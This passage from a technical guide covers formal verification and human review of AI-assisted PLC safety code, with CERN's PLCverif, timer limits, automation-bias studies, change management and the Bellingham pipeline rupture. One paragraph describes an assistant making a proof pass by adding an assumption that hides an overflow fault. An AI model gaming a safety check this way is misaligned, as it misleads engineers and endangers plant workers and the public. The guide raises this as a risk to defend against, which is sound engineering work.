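| Jammed `Reset` clears the trip | holds | fails | holds |
| Valve output always FALSE | holds | holds | fails |
| `RETAIN` missing | holds | holds | holds |

The last program is wrong but passes every check, because a model that starts once and then scans forever includes no power cuts. When the engineer adds a power cut to the model, the second property fails.

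### How a checker searches a larger program

Listing transitions one by one soon becomes impossible, so checkers handle many at once. Some, such as NuSMV and its successor nuXmv, can compute the set of all reachable states in a compressed form. Others use bounded model checking, which turns a fixed number of scans into one logical formula and uses a solver to search for inputs that break the property. This is good at finding faults, but a clean result for 20 scans does not rule out a fault at scan 21, which the tank's controller reaches in about two seconds at ten scans a second.

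A method called k-induction extends the bounded result to every scan. It shows that the first few scans are safe, and then that a further scan cannot break the property. The tank's first property suits k-induction well because one scan from any state preserves that property.

The latch property is harder to prove because the second part of the proof may start from a state in which a trip is awaiting its reset but `Tripped` is FALSE. The program can never reach that state, but nothing in the proof excludes it, so the valve opens and the proof fails. The engineer must either add the fact that `Tripped` is TRUE whenever a trip is awaiting its reset, or use a checker that computes the reachable states.

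In *ESBMC-PLC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) measured this difference with a k-induction tool for ladder diagrams. They wrote two families of programs whose safety depended on earlier scans. Their tool found every planted fault but proved none of the safe versions, while NuSMV proved them all. An "unknown" result from such a tool therefore doesn't establish whether a program is safe.

### PLCverif at CERN

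Few control engineers could write a model for nuXmv by hand. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built a free tool called PLCverif to do it for them. The status paper *PLCverif* (2022) gives two reasons why model checking is rare in this field: the models are hard to write, and many real programs have too many states to search. PLCverif deals with the first and reduces the second:

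1. The engineer imports the program, in one of Siemens' textual languages or as a diagram exported from Siemens' programming tool.
2. The engineer enters the requirement as an assertion in the code, by filling in a template, or in restricted English.
3. PLCverif translates the program into a network of states and transitions, and removes the parts that cannot affect this requirement.
4. It passes the result to nuXmv or another checker.
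5. It reports whether the requirement holds and, if not, translates the counterexample back into the program's own variables.

The restricted English comes from FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool. For the tank, an engineer might write "TankControl shall always satisfy (!HighOK => !InletValve)", where `!` means "not". FRET turns this into temporal logic. It can also express requirements about the past, such as that a valve has not been open for more than a set number of scans. Someone still has to match each name in the requirement to a variable in the program. If they choose the wrong variable, the proof may be valid but it will apply to the wrong signal.

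The best published results concern the system that keeps people out of CERN's SPS accelerator while the beam is on. Its controllers run one general program with different settings for each of 16 zones, so the program has to be safe under every setting. Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, report three of the checks:

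| Function | Size | Question | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone status | About 700 lines | Does it compute "safe" as specified, for all 16 safety chains? | Yes | 41 s |
| Mode change | About 1,200 lines | Does it switch to beam mode only as specified? | No: the specification lacked a variable | 93 s |
| Mode change | The same | Does it release an access key only as specified? | No: the program had a bug | 147 s |

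The team corrected the key-release bug before the system went into service. The zone status function has about 2¹⁸⁴⁶ combinations of inputs and settings, which no test campaign could cover. Some other functions had so many inputs and settings that the checker could not search all their states, a problem called state explosion. The published times come only from functions that PLCverif could handle.

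CERN later checked a complete safety program for another laboratory, GSI in Germany. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes the work of three independent teams. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program and another verified it. The program used ready-made Siemens blocks whose code Siemens hides. The verifiers ran each block in a simulator, recorded its outputs over time, wrote their own version and checked that it matched the recordings. Their version of one block, which monitors whether a device has responded to a command, took about 100 lines. A proof that relies on such a copy holds only if the copy also behaves like the original in situations the verifiers did not simulate.

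### Timers

Safety logic uses many timers. They delay a trip so that waves don't set it off, limit how long a bypass may last, and raise an alarm if a valve doesn't close in time.

Timers also multiply the number of states, because the elapsed time is part of the program's state. A 10-second timer counted in scans of 100 milliseconds has 101 possible values, so adding one to the tank program could turn four states into 404. A second timer could raise that to 40,804. If both timers counted in milliseconds, there could be about 400 million states.

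*SemaPLC* reports how often PLCverif with nuXmv reached a verdict, either way, on 1,293 programs that its agent had written:

| Programs with | Programs | Properties | Reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither timers nor real numbers | 916 | 4,653 | 75.7% |
| Real numbers | 345 | 1,845 | 87.0% |
| On-delay timers | 32 | 174 | 0% |

None of the 174 timer properties produced an answer, mainly because the set-up did not support some constructs and the program translation failed. This result applies to one chain of tools and does not show what is possible in principle. Dantas and colleagues ran PLCverif with NuSMV on ten small ladder programs with timers, converted into Siemens' language, and got an answer for each within two seconds. But earlier in the year the same group had reported in *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) that nuXmv reached the 120-second time limit on some programs with several timers.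 An engineer should try the chosen tools on a typical timer program from the plant before planning to rely on them.

A missing verdict is easy to mistake for a pass because the tool reports no violation. Safety logic without a verdict should be treated as unchecked. If a site's tools behaved as SemaPLC's did, they could prove the simple interlocks but would return no verdict on delayed trips, which are harder to test.

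The engineer can avoid this problem by checking the logic separately from the timing. Suppose the tank's trip waits 10 seconds after `HighOK` goes FALSE. The first property no longer holds, because the valve may stay open during the delay. The engineer can replace it with "whenever the delay has expired, the valve is closed" and let the checker treat the timer's output as an input that may be TRUE or FALSE in any scan. A proof then covers every way the timer could behave, though the checker occasionally reports a counterexample that no real timer could produce. A separate test must show that the delay lasts 10 seconds.

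*A Verification-Aware Pipeline for Programmable Logic Controllers* (Ebrahimi Salari, Enoiu and colleagues) makes a similar simplification. It verifies 13 program units from an industrial brake system, treating each timer as either expired or not. The proofs therefore cover the braking logic but not whether it acts in time. For one unit, the paper verifies an abstract version of the requirements instead of the diagram.

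Exact deadlines can be proved in simple cases. With added facts about how timers work, Dantas and colleagues proved deadlines for single timers of up to 20 seconds, each in under 0.2 seconds. Two timers in series still needed bounded checking, which scales badly. Confirming one 2-second deadline over 201 scans took 32 seconds when every scan lasted exactly 10 milliseconds. When scans could last from 10 to 30 milliseconds, the checker timed out at nine scans. These deadlines assume that scans stay within the stated range. In one experiment, a single 40-millisecond scan in a 10-millisecond task raised a proved limit from 50 milliseconds to 80. The engineer therefore needs scan times measured on the real controller.

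### Real numbers and vendor dialects

Controllers round real numbers, so a checker that uses exact arithmetic can miss faults caused by rounding. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, found one in aircraft code that picks the middle of three redundant signals by choosing the one nearest their average. If a failed sensor reads about 10²⁴, rounding makes the other two readings appear equally far from the average, and the code chooses a value near zero instead of the correct one, 2.0. A checker that modelled the rounding found this fault after one that used exact arithmetic had missed it. Siemens avoids the problem by barring real numbers from its safety programs, so the tank's level would have to be a whole number there.

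A proof also applies only to the dialect that the model describes. *PLC Program Translation for Verification Purposes* (Darvas, Majzik and Blanco Viñuela, 2017) shows that the language standard is ambiguous and that Siemens' versions differ from it, most of all in Structured Text and Instruction List.

Even on-delay timers differ between libraries. Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues describe some vendor and older libraries whose timers keep their count when the input drops briefly, whereas the standard timer restarts from zero. With a delay of five scans and an input that is on in every scan except scan 3, the standard timer finishes at the end of scan 8 and the other at the end of scan 6. If the timer delays a trip, a proof that assumes the wrong version gives the wrong time for the trip.

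Dantas and colleagues found a similar mistake in their own benchmark, which listed a textbook motor interlock as unsafe. The counterexample had come from a tool that read each output's value from the previous scan. A real PLC uses the value just written, which makes the interlock safe. Their tool now rejects any program outside the subset it models, which is the right behaviour but limits its use. It accepted only 28% of 413 ladder programs from public projects, most of them for teaching or hobbies.

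### Wrong properties, and models that write them

Even specialists write faulty properties. When PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that SemaPLC reused from an earlier benchmark, they found defects in the properties or other scoring rules of 43 tasks. Some had wrong constants or contradicted each other, and some were true of any program. A property can also be vacuous, meaning it holds only because the situation it describes never arises. For example, if a program can never start the second pump, "the two pumps never run together" is true but useless. Dantas and colleagues found two vacuous properties among 207 by automatically checking whether the situation each one describes could occur.

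Writing properties is slow, so it is a natural task to give an assistant. Wang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the code for nine aircraft control programs and 58 requirements, and had it write the properties. Of these, 46 (79%) were logically equivalent to properties that specialists had written by hand. Some of the other 12 were not the model's mistakes, because the specialists had no property to compare. But the model misread two requirements, left out a necessary assumption in two more and swapped a pair. The comparison also showed that the specialists' check for one requirement wrongly ignored inputs above 50.

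The checker then reached a verdict on 27 of the 58 properties, as many as NASA's established tools had. Thirteen of the 27 belonged to a program that had supplied the training cases, so the rate on unfamiliar programs was lower. The programs had at most 251 lines. Newer models would probably write better properties. The researchers note that their process did not have a person review the model's interpretation of a requirement before it became a property.

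That review matters most when the same assistant writes the code. Suppose someone asks for a backup like the one at Taum Sauk, where either of two wet probes should stop the pumps, and the assistant understands that both must be wet. It writes the program that way, along with this property:

```
G ((Probe1 AND Probe2) -> NOT PumpRun)
```

The checker proves the property for every possible input. The original, safer logic would also satisfy the property, so the proof does not distinguish the good program from the bad one. If the property used `OR` instead of `AND`, the checker would produce a counterexample with one wet probe and a running pump. This kind of mistake is more dangerous in a proof than in a test, because people who hear that a program is "proved" may stop looking for faults.

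As with tests, hiding the code from the assistant doesn't help if the requirement is ambiguous. A person should therefore write or approve each property in plain words, working from the safety requirement. The engineer can also check the properties against programs with planted faults, as in the table of tank programs above.

Ebrahimi Salari and colleagues sensibly had a language model draft the routine code around each proof and had people decide the assumptions and properties.

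### Generating the code by fixed rules

If a specification is precise enough to prove a program against, a simple tool can often write the program from it. Germinario, Fernández and Blanco, in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*, describe how CERN does this for Siemens safety controllers. The engineer fills in a cause-and-effect matrix, with sensors in the rows and actions in the columns. For a version of the tank it might read:

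| Cause | Close inlet valve | Sound alarm |
|---|---|---|
| `HighOK` | N | N |
| `StopButton` | X | |
| `VapourAlarm` | TON(5) | X |

`X` means that the cause triggers the action when it is TRUE, `N` when it is FALSE, and `TON(5)` when it has been TRUE for more than five seconds. Any one entry in a column is enough to trigger that column's action. The generator turns each column into ladder logic by fixed rules, so the same matrix always gives the same program.

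CERN tried the generator on a safety system with more than 350 variables and 19 matrices, for a test bench for superconducting magnets. An engineer had spent a great deal of time writing the existing program by hand. The generated program was intended for a future upgrade, so the trial shows that the method can handle a program of that size but not how it performs in service.

The generator is not certified, so CERN also derives properties and test cases from the matrix and checks the generated program against them. These checks would reveal a mistake in the translation, but not an `X` where the engineer should have put an `N`, because the code, properties and tests would all contain the same error. A matrix of this kind also has no memory, so it can't describe the tank's latch. The latch would need another form of specification, such as a state machine, which the CERN tool did not yet accept.

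### Verified compilation in nuclear control

A proof about source code or a diagram says nothing about errors that the compiler introduces afterwards. The nuclear supplier Framatome addresses this in its TELEPERM XS system, which can shut down reactors. According to Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, engineers draw function block diagrams from a library of more than 100 qualified blocks. The remaining steps are automatic, and nobody may intervene in them:

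1. A generator translates the diagram into the programming language C.
2. A separate program, which shares no code with the generator, compares the C with the diagram. It checks that every block and connection is present, that nothing has been added, and that each block runs before those that use its result.
3. If everything matches, a compiler called CompCert produces the machine code. A computer-checked proof shows that CompCert's translation steps preserve the meaning of the program.

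The proof does not cover a few parts of CompCert or the linker that joins the compiled pieces. Berard and Kreckel also say that the chain does not replace full testing of the finished system. It does justify relying on simulations and model checking of the diagram, because the controller will run what the diagram shows. Most plants have no such compiler, so they should still repeat the important tests on the real controller.

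### What is left for the assistant

In chains like these, there is no reason for the assistant to write the final code, since fixed rules do that more predictably. It can still help with the specification, where many errors begin. It can turn a page of prose into a draft matrix and point out the cells the text leaves undecided. A person can check a row of the matrix against the plant's hazard study much faster than they can check the ladder logic generated from it. The assistant can also suggest properties the engineer has missed, such as what happens after a power cut. It can draft copies of hidden vendor blocks for comparison with recordings.

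An assistant can also help after a proof fails. The counterexample may run to dozens of scans, and the assistant can pick out where things went wrong. The engineer can check this explanation by replaying the inputs.

An assistant told to make a proof succeed should not be allowed to change the property or the assumptions. For the order fault, it could add the assumption that nobody requests filling while `HighOK` is FALSE. The checker would then report that the property holds, but the tank would still overflow. The engineer should keep properties and assumptions in a file that the assistant cannot edit, and treat any proposed change to them as a change to the safety requirements.

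## Reviewing AI-written logic without being led by it

Tests and proofs still need a person to judge whether the expected outputs and properties are right, and someone has to read the program before it runs in a plant. But in experiments, people miss about half of the faults they are looking for, and an AI's analysis can narrow where they look. An engineer who works out what a program should do before seeing the draft is more likely to notice where it is wrong.

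### How often people accept a wrong answer

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied a task similar to approving the properties in a proof. They showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an assertion (a statement that should hold for the function's result) written by a language model. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

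Suppose engineers judged control programs at those rates. About 12% of the compiled programs in CycleBench were wrong, so 1,000 of them would divide like this:

| | Programs | Engineer accepts | Engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 879 | 650 | 229 |
| Wrong | 121 | 62 | 59 |

Of the 712 accepted programs, 62 would be wrong, so the review would cut the share of wrong programs only from 12.1% to 8.7%. These figures are only illustrative, because judging one assertion in two minutes is a different task from reviewing a control program. The study included no human-written assertions, so it doesn't show that AI's mistakes are harder to spot than people's.

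Comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. The comment `(* trip: close the valve *)` in the faulty tank program is similarly incomplete because it doesn't mention the later line that overrides the trip.

Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people to think aloud. Many compared the assertion with the documentation clause by clause. This comparison would miss the order fault, because each clause of the tank's requirement has a matching line.

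### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it oneself. Anchoring is the influence of a first estimate on later judgement, even when people know they should adjust it. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

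The closest experiment on code review is reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). In it, 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs containing planted faults and other quality problems. Developers started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third with a review by GPT-4, which identified 42% of the planted problems on average.

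| | No AI review | AI review first |
|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes |

Developers did not find more of the planted problems when they had the AI review. The AI correctly identified 42% of them, so if developers had kept all those findings and found half of the rest, they would have reached 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). Instead, they stayed close to the lines the AI had flagged and found few other planted problems. Some problems may have been hard for both people and GPT-4, which would also lower the total. The difference in time was not statistically significant.

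In the remaining reviews, the researchers gave developers a list of every planted problem and presented it as AI-written. The developers usually kept the whole list. So a better assistant would raise the number of faults found, but reviewers would still find few of the faults it missed. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own.

Labelling a draft as AI-written may not make reviewers more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. The label "used AI" didn't change their ratings or the number of comments they left, but a senior job title raised the ratings of identical code. The study didn't measure how many faults the engineers found, and some may have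 overlooked the AI label. Still, the effect of job titles is a reason to hide the submitter's title from the reviewer, who could otherwise trust an assistant's draft more because a senior engineer submitted it.

### How good AI hazard analysis is

A reviewer might also ask an assistant which hazards to look for. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (February 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues gave the same plant drawing to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. All four produced hazard worksheets that scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The proposed safeguards were mostly procedures, which depend on people following them.

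Newer models have a similar weakness in grading risk. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on car hazards that certified engineers had already analysed. All the cases involved unintended drive force in different traffic situations. Given three worked examples, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the malfunction led to the dangerous event.

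The models then had to assign each case a safety level, the car industry's counterpart to a SIL. They wrongly assigned no level to 14.9% of the cases that engineers had said needed one. When they were also told to write out their reasoning first, this error rate rose to 41.0%. Results may differ for plant hazards, but an assistant's explanation of why a trip needs no SIL is not a reason to skip the calculation.

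AI can also produce hazard lists faster than people can check them. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. A team that spent two minutes on each row would need nearly seven hours to read them, before looking for anything missing.

### The competence shadow

Siddique calls the narrowing effect of an AI's analysis the "competence shadow" and describes four ways it arises. The tank examples here are illustrations, and the last column gives the share of the reviewer's ability that Siddique assumes remains after each effect.

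| Effect | What could happen with the tank | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: the reviewer thinks in the AI's categories | The AI lists equipment failures, so nobody considers a delivery larger than the free space | 0.8 |
| Attention: checking the list takes most of the time | The engineer verifies eight rows and never looks for a ninth | 0.3 |
| Confidence: the reviewer doubts findings that the AI lacks | The engineer suspects that the gauge can stick, but drops the idea | 0.7 |
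| Time: managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast | A 40-hour analysis gets 24 hours | 0.6 |

Siddique then compares four ways to arrange the work. In the example, a person alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%.

| Arrangement | Order of work | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent | Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
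| AI as clerk | People do the analysis; the AI formats it and cross-references standards | 84% |
| Person first | A person writes the analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

For one reviewer who sees the AI's analysis first, the formula is:

```
share found = A + (1 − A) × s × t × H
```

`A` is the share of hazards that the AI finds and `H` is the share that the person would find alone. `s` combines the first three effects, so it is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and `t` is the 0.6 for lost time:

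```
0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68
```

Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65. The reviewer would find about 30 of the other 35 when working alone, but finds only three of them when working with the AI. The team ends up with 68 hazards instead of the 85 the reviewer would have found alone.

Siddique chose these parameters as plausible estimates, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. In a rough comparison using the same formula, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept about 28% of their usual ability to find what the AI had missed. Siddique assumes 17% before any loss of time, so the real effect may be milder, but one small experiment on ordinary software isn't enough to show that.

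According to the paper, reading the AI's analysis first does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's own formula gives a threshold of 84%. The 90% figure for having the person go first assumes that the person loses no time. If that person's time were also cut from 40 hours to 24, the figure would be about 67%, no better than letting the AI go first. Putting the person first therefore helps only if managers leave enough time for it.

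An experiment cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) also supports that order. People relied less on a wrong AI answer when they had to work on the task before seeing it, although this took more effort. Reviewers may resist the extra work. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two versions of a review tool at a Swedish company, and developers generally preferred to get the AI's review first.

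### A review procedure

The independence rules in safety standards determine who may review a program, but a reviewer from another department can be led by the AI's logic just as easily. The steps below control what the reviewer sees and when.

1. **List the hazards first.** Working from the requirement, the drawings and the hazard study, the reviewer writes down what could go wrong and which interlocks should prevent it. The reviewer saves this list before opening the draft.
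2. **Hide the comments and the assistant's summary.** The reviewer compares the code with the requirement and the list.
3. **Trace every output.** For each output, the reviewer finds every place that writes to it, including other tasks, function blocks and SCADA commands, and works out which write takes effect last.
4. **Try to break it.** For each interlock, the reviewer looks for inputs that would defeat it. Kaufman and Murali's participants mostly tried such counterexamples only after they already suspected a fault.
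5. **Bring back the comments.** The reviewer settles each one marked as an assumption or as needing confirmation.
6. **Get an AI review.** In a new conversation, an assistant reviews the code against the requirement without seeing the reviewer's list. The reviewer checks each finding and looks into every difference between the two.
7. **Record what nobody checked.** The record also states the program version and whether the reviewer saw any AI analysis before making the list.

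The first step matters more for AI-written code because the reviewer may have nobody to ask about a puzzling line. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), programmers complain that they have to reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code before they can check it. With a written requirement and their own list, the reviewer has something to check the code against.

Reviewers also need short sessions. In Kaufman and Murali's pilot, participants began to lose attention after ten assertions. An assistant can deliver 40 function blocks in an afternoon, but reviewers should spread them over several sessions.

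### Reviewing the faulty tank program

For the tank, the reviewer's list might look like this:

| Situation | What the valve must do |
|---|---|
| `HighOK` is FALSE, for any level reading | Stay closed |
| Trip is stored and nobody has pressed `Reset` | Stay closed |
| `Reset` is pressed while `HighOK` is FALSE | Stay closed |
| Level reads 80% or more | Stay closed |
| Power returns after a trip | Stay closed |
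| Level reading stops changing during filling | The requirement doesn't specify: ask |

The reviewer then opens the faulty program and finds two statements that write to `InletValve`:

| Order | Statement | When it runs | Can a later line override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `InletValve := FALSE` | Only when `Tripped` is TRUE | Yes, in every scan |
| 2 | `InletValve := FillRequest AND (Level < 80.0)` | In every scan | No |

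The second statement doesn't contain `Tripped`, and the reviewer finds no use of it elsewhere that affects an output. The first three rows of the list and the power-loss row therefore fail whenever `FillRequest` is on and the level reads below 80%. The reviewer has found the fault without running the program or thinking of a stuck transmitter.

A reviewer who started from the assistant's summary could easily miss this. The summary might read, "The high-level switch latches a trip, the trip closes the valve, and normal filling stops at 80%." The reviewer can find a line in the program for each statement, so they all seem correct.

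The last row of the list shows that neither version detects a level reading that has stopped changing. Code review alone would probably miss this gap, because the correct program has it too. The independent switch should still prevent an overflow, but the operator gets no warning that the gauge has failed. An alarm for a stuck reading might have helped at Buncefield, where the gauge had stuck repeatedly.

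The record for the corrected program could then state:

- The reviewer listed the hazards before seeing the code or any AI analysis.
- The reviewer traced every write to `InletValve` and `Tripped` in this version.
- Nobody has checked that `HighOK` goes FALSE when the switch wire breaks.
- Nobody has checked the scaling of `Level` on the real controller.
- Nobody has checked that the valve closes when its output is FALSE.
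- The missing alarm for a stuck gauge is waiting for the process engineer's decision.

### Faults that assistants catch

People also write faulty control logic and miss faults in it, as they did at Taum Sauk. The unaided developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment missed half of the planted problems. Refusing an assistant's help with review would leave many of these faults in place.

Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that even a mediocre assistant can be a valuable second check. If a person finds 80% of the hazards and an assistant independently finds 70%, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the person is tired and finds only 50%, the pair still misses just 15%. These worked examples assume that the two make different mistakes. Whether they do depends partly on the order of work, because a reviewer who starts from the assistant's list will tend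 to miss what it missed.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed changes that AI agents had made to a Python web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's original tests, but 55 of them were wrong. Opus rejected 55% of the wrong changes at its high effort setting and 33% at its low setting. Its reviews cost about 9 cents each on average. Across three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

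An AI review would therefore have stopped about half of the faults the tests missed, for almost nothing. But it would have approved the other 45%, so it can't replace a person's review. Two of the three authors work for a company whose product uses this kind of review. All three acknowledge that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

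AI assistants sometimes check material that human reviewers would skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers. One noted that the AI had found a possible error in a paper's raw code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. If real, the error would undermine the paper's main data. A control engineer with 3,000 lines to read might skip the tedious parts for similar reasons.

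How well an AI assistant reviews a program depends heavily on what it has been told about the plant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one fault in each of a few small functions. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on whether the broken rule was evident from the code. One fault made aircraft maintenance due only after both of two limits had passed, when either should have been enough. The change at Taum Sauk was of the same kind, and the code alone doesn't show which version is right. An assistant reviewing a trip should therefore receive the safety requirement along with the program.

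Someone must still check what the assistant reports. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), AI is better at finding bugs than at determining which of its findings are real.

### Keeping the skill to review

An engineer who rarely writes or traces control logic may gradually lose the ability to review it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) bases its advice about this risk on Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which argued that people lose skills they no longer practise but still need when automation fails. Bainbridge wrote about industrial automation, so the argument fits control engineers well, but it is not evidence about AI assistants.

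Recent results on AI and skill are mixed. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (2025) quotes a randomized experiment by Anthropic, which found that using an assistant "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities". A reviewer most needs the last two of these skills. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI gained about a quarter more from a study session than those without, and a smaller advantage remained a week later.

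How people use the assistant may explain part of the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers, suggests that skill suffers when AI replaces practice and may grow faster when it adds to practice. The programmers made their own choices about using AI, so the study can't show that AI use caused the difference in skill. None of these studies followed control engineers for years, which is how long a loss of skill would take to become noticeable at a plant.

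The review procedure provides some of the practice, because the engineer has to think through the hazards and trace the outputs unaided. Newer engineers should also write some interlocks from scratch, then compare them with the assistant's version. A plant can test its reviewers by giving them a mix of sound copies of old programs and copies with known faults added, such as the order fault or a missing `NOT`, then recording how many faults each reviewer catches and how often they reject good code. The copies must stay off any system that can load a program into a live controller.

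## Putting changes into a running plant or SCADA system

Loading a program that has passed its tests and review can still cause harm that no one could have predicted from the code, because the result also depends on what the plant is doing at that moment and what the old program has stored in memory. Changes to the SCADA system can take away the operators' view of the plant or their control over it, even when the PLC programs stay the same.

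### From approved file to live equipment

Management of change is the procedure a plant uses to decide whether a change may go ahead, and it is needed for a one-line edit to a trip just as it is for a new pump. US rules for sites with highly hazardous chemicals, for example, require a written procedure that covers the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.

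For a new version of the tank program, the steps might be:

| Step | What people do | Go on only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve | Sign for one exact file, identified by a checksum (a number calculated from its contents) | The hazard study still holds, and someone has the authority to call off the work |
| 2. Factory acceptance test | Run the test table on a controller of the right type with simulated inputs, while the customer watches | Every row matches |
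| 3. Back up | Read the program, settings and stored values out of the live controller | The program matches the last approved copy |
| 4. Make the process safe | Finish the delivery, stop the pump, lock a hand valve shut upstream, tell the operators | Someone has noted whether a trip is stored |
| 5. Load | Stop the controller, load the file, read it back | The checksum is the approved one |
| 6. Site acceptance test | Disconnect the real switch wire and look at the real valve, then repeat for the other physical checks | The valve shuts, and every wire is back in place |
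| 7. Watch | Stay by the hand valve during the first delivery and compare the displayed level with a dip measurement | The two agree at several levels |
| 8. Close | File the new backup, update the drawings, remove temporary bypasses | The operators accept the change |

Step 3 often reveals that the live program differs from the approved copy. This means somebody has edited the controller since the copy was approved, perhaps to make a repair during a night call-out. The assistant probably worked from the approved copy, so loading the new file would erase that repair.

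Before loading the new program, the team should decide what would make them go back to the old one, for instance a displayed level more than one percentage point from the dip measurement. Going back may also require undoing wiring changes. Suppose an electrician has rewired the high-level switch to read FALSE at high level, where the old program expects TRUE. If the team reloaded only the old program, it would not fill a tank at a safe level, and it would let someone reset the trip while the tank was too full.

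### Editing a controller while it runs

Most PLCs can load a program in two ways. A full download stops the old program and starts the new one from its initial values. An online change swaps in the changed parts between two scans, while the outputs stay live and most variables keep their values.

An online change can move equipment even if the new logic is identical to the old. Suppose the tank has tripped and drained to 70%, and the program is waiting for someone to press `Reset`. An assistant has renamed `Tripped` to `HighLevelTrip` for clarity, and when an engineer loads the edit online, the controller treats the new name as a new variable.

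| | Old program, last scan | New program, first scan |
|---|---|---|
| `FillRequest` | TRUE | TRUE |
| `Level` | 70% | 70% |
| `HighOK` | TRUE | TRUE |
| Stored trip | `Tripped` = TRUE | `HighLevelTrip` = FALSE |
| Inlet valve | closed | **open** |

The renamed program would pass every row of the test table and every proof, because those start from a fresh program and the fault occurs in the switch from the old version to the new one. A new copy of a function block causes similar trouble. If someone is holding `Reset` down when the edit loads, a fresh `R_TRIG` has no record of earlier scans and treats the held button as a new press. And if an edit changes two blocks that exchange data, some controllers may run the new version of one with the old version of the other until both have loaded.

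Loading a program into a stopped controller avoids the live outputs but can erase a stored trip. On some controllers, a full download resets even variables marked `RETAIN`, so the latch survives a power cut but not a download. This is why someone notes the trip and locks a hand valve in step 4.

For some processes, such as furnaces and refinery units, shutdown and restart are the most dangerous periods. An online change can be the better choice for these if the edit is small, affects no safety function, and has a planned initial value for every stored variable it adds or renames. The engineer should also rehearse the change on a test controller by running the old program, putting it into a tripped state, loading the edit and watching the outputs.

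### The Bellingham pipeline

On 10 June 1999 a petrol pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, while its SCADA system was not responding. About 237,000 gallons ran into a creek in a public park and caught fire an hour and a half later. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the afternoon from the computers' event logs and interviews with staff. The controller operating that pipeline declined to be interviewed because of a criminal investigation. The main events, from NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), were:

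| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 3:00 pm | The system administrator adds two records, meant for pump vibration data, to the history database on the live SCADA computer |
| 3:10 | The computer starts to log database errors; the administrator finds nothing wrong with the records and leaves for about 15 minutes |
| 3:18:58 | The computer fails to carry out a command to start a second pump, the usual response to rising pressure |
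| 3:23:34 | An electrician at another station shuts down a pump by hand, at the controller's request |
| 3:24:53 | The Bayview terminal shuts down without a command; high pressure there then makes its inlet valve close |
| 3:27 to 3:28 | Pressure behind the valve rises from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch, and the pipe bursts |

A backup computer was available, but it automatically copied every database change from the main one. The SCADA problems kept the controller from promptly recognising the rupture, and the controller restarted the pipeline, according to a press release from the NTSB (2002).

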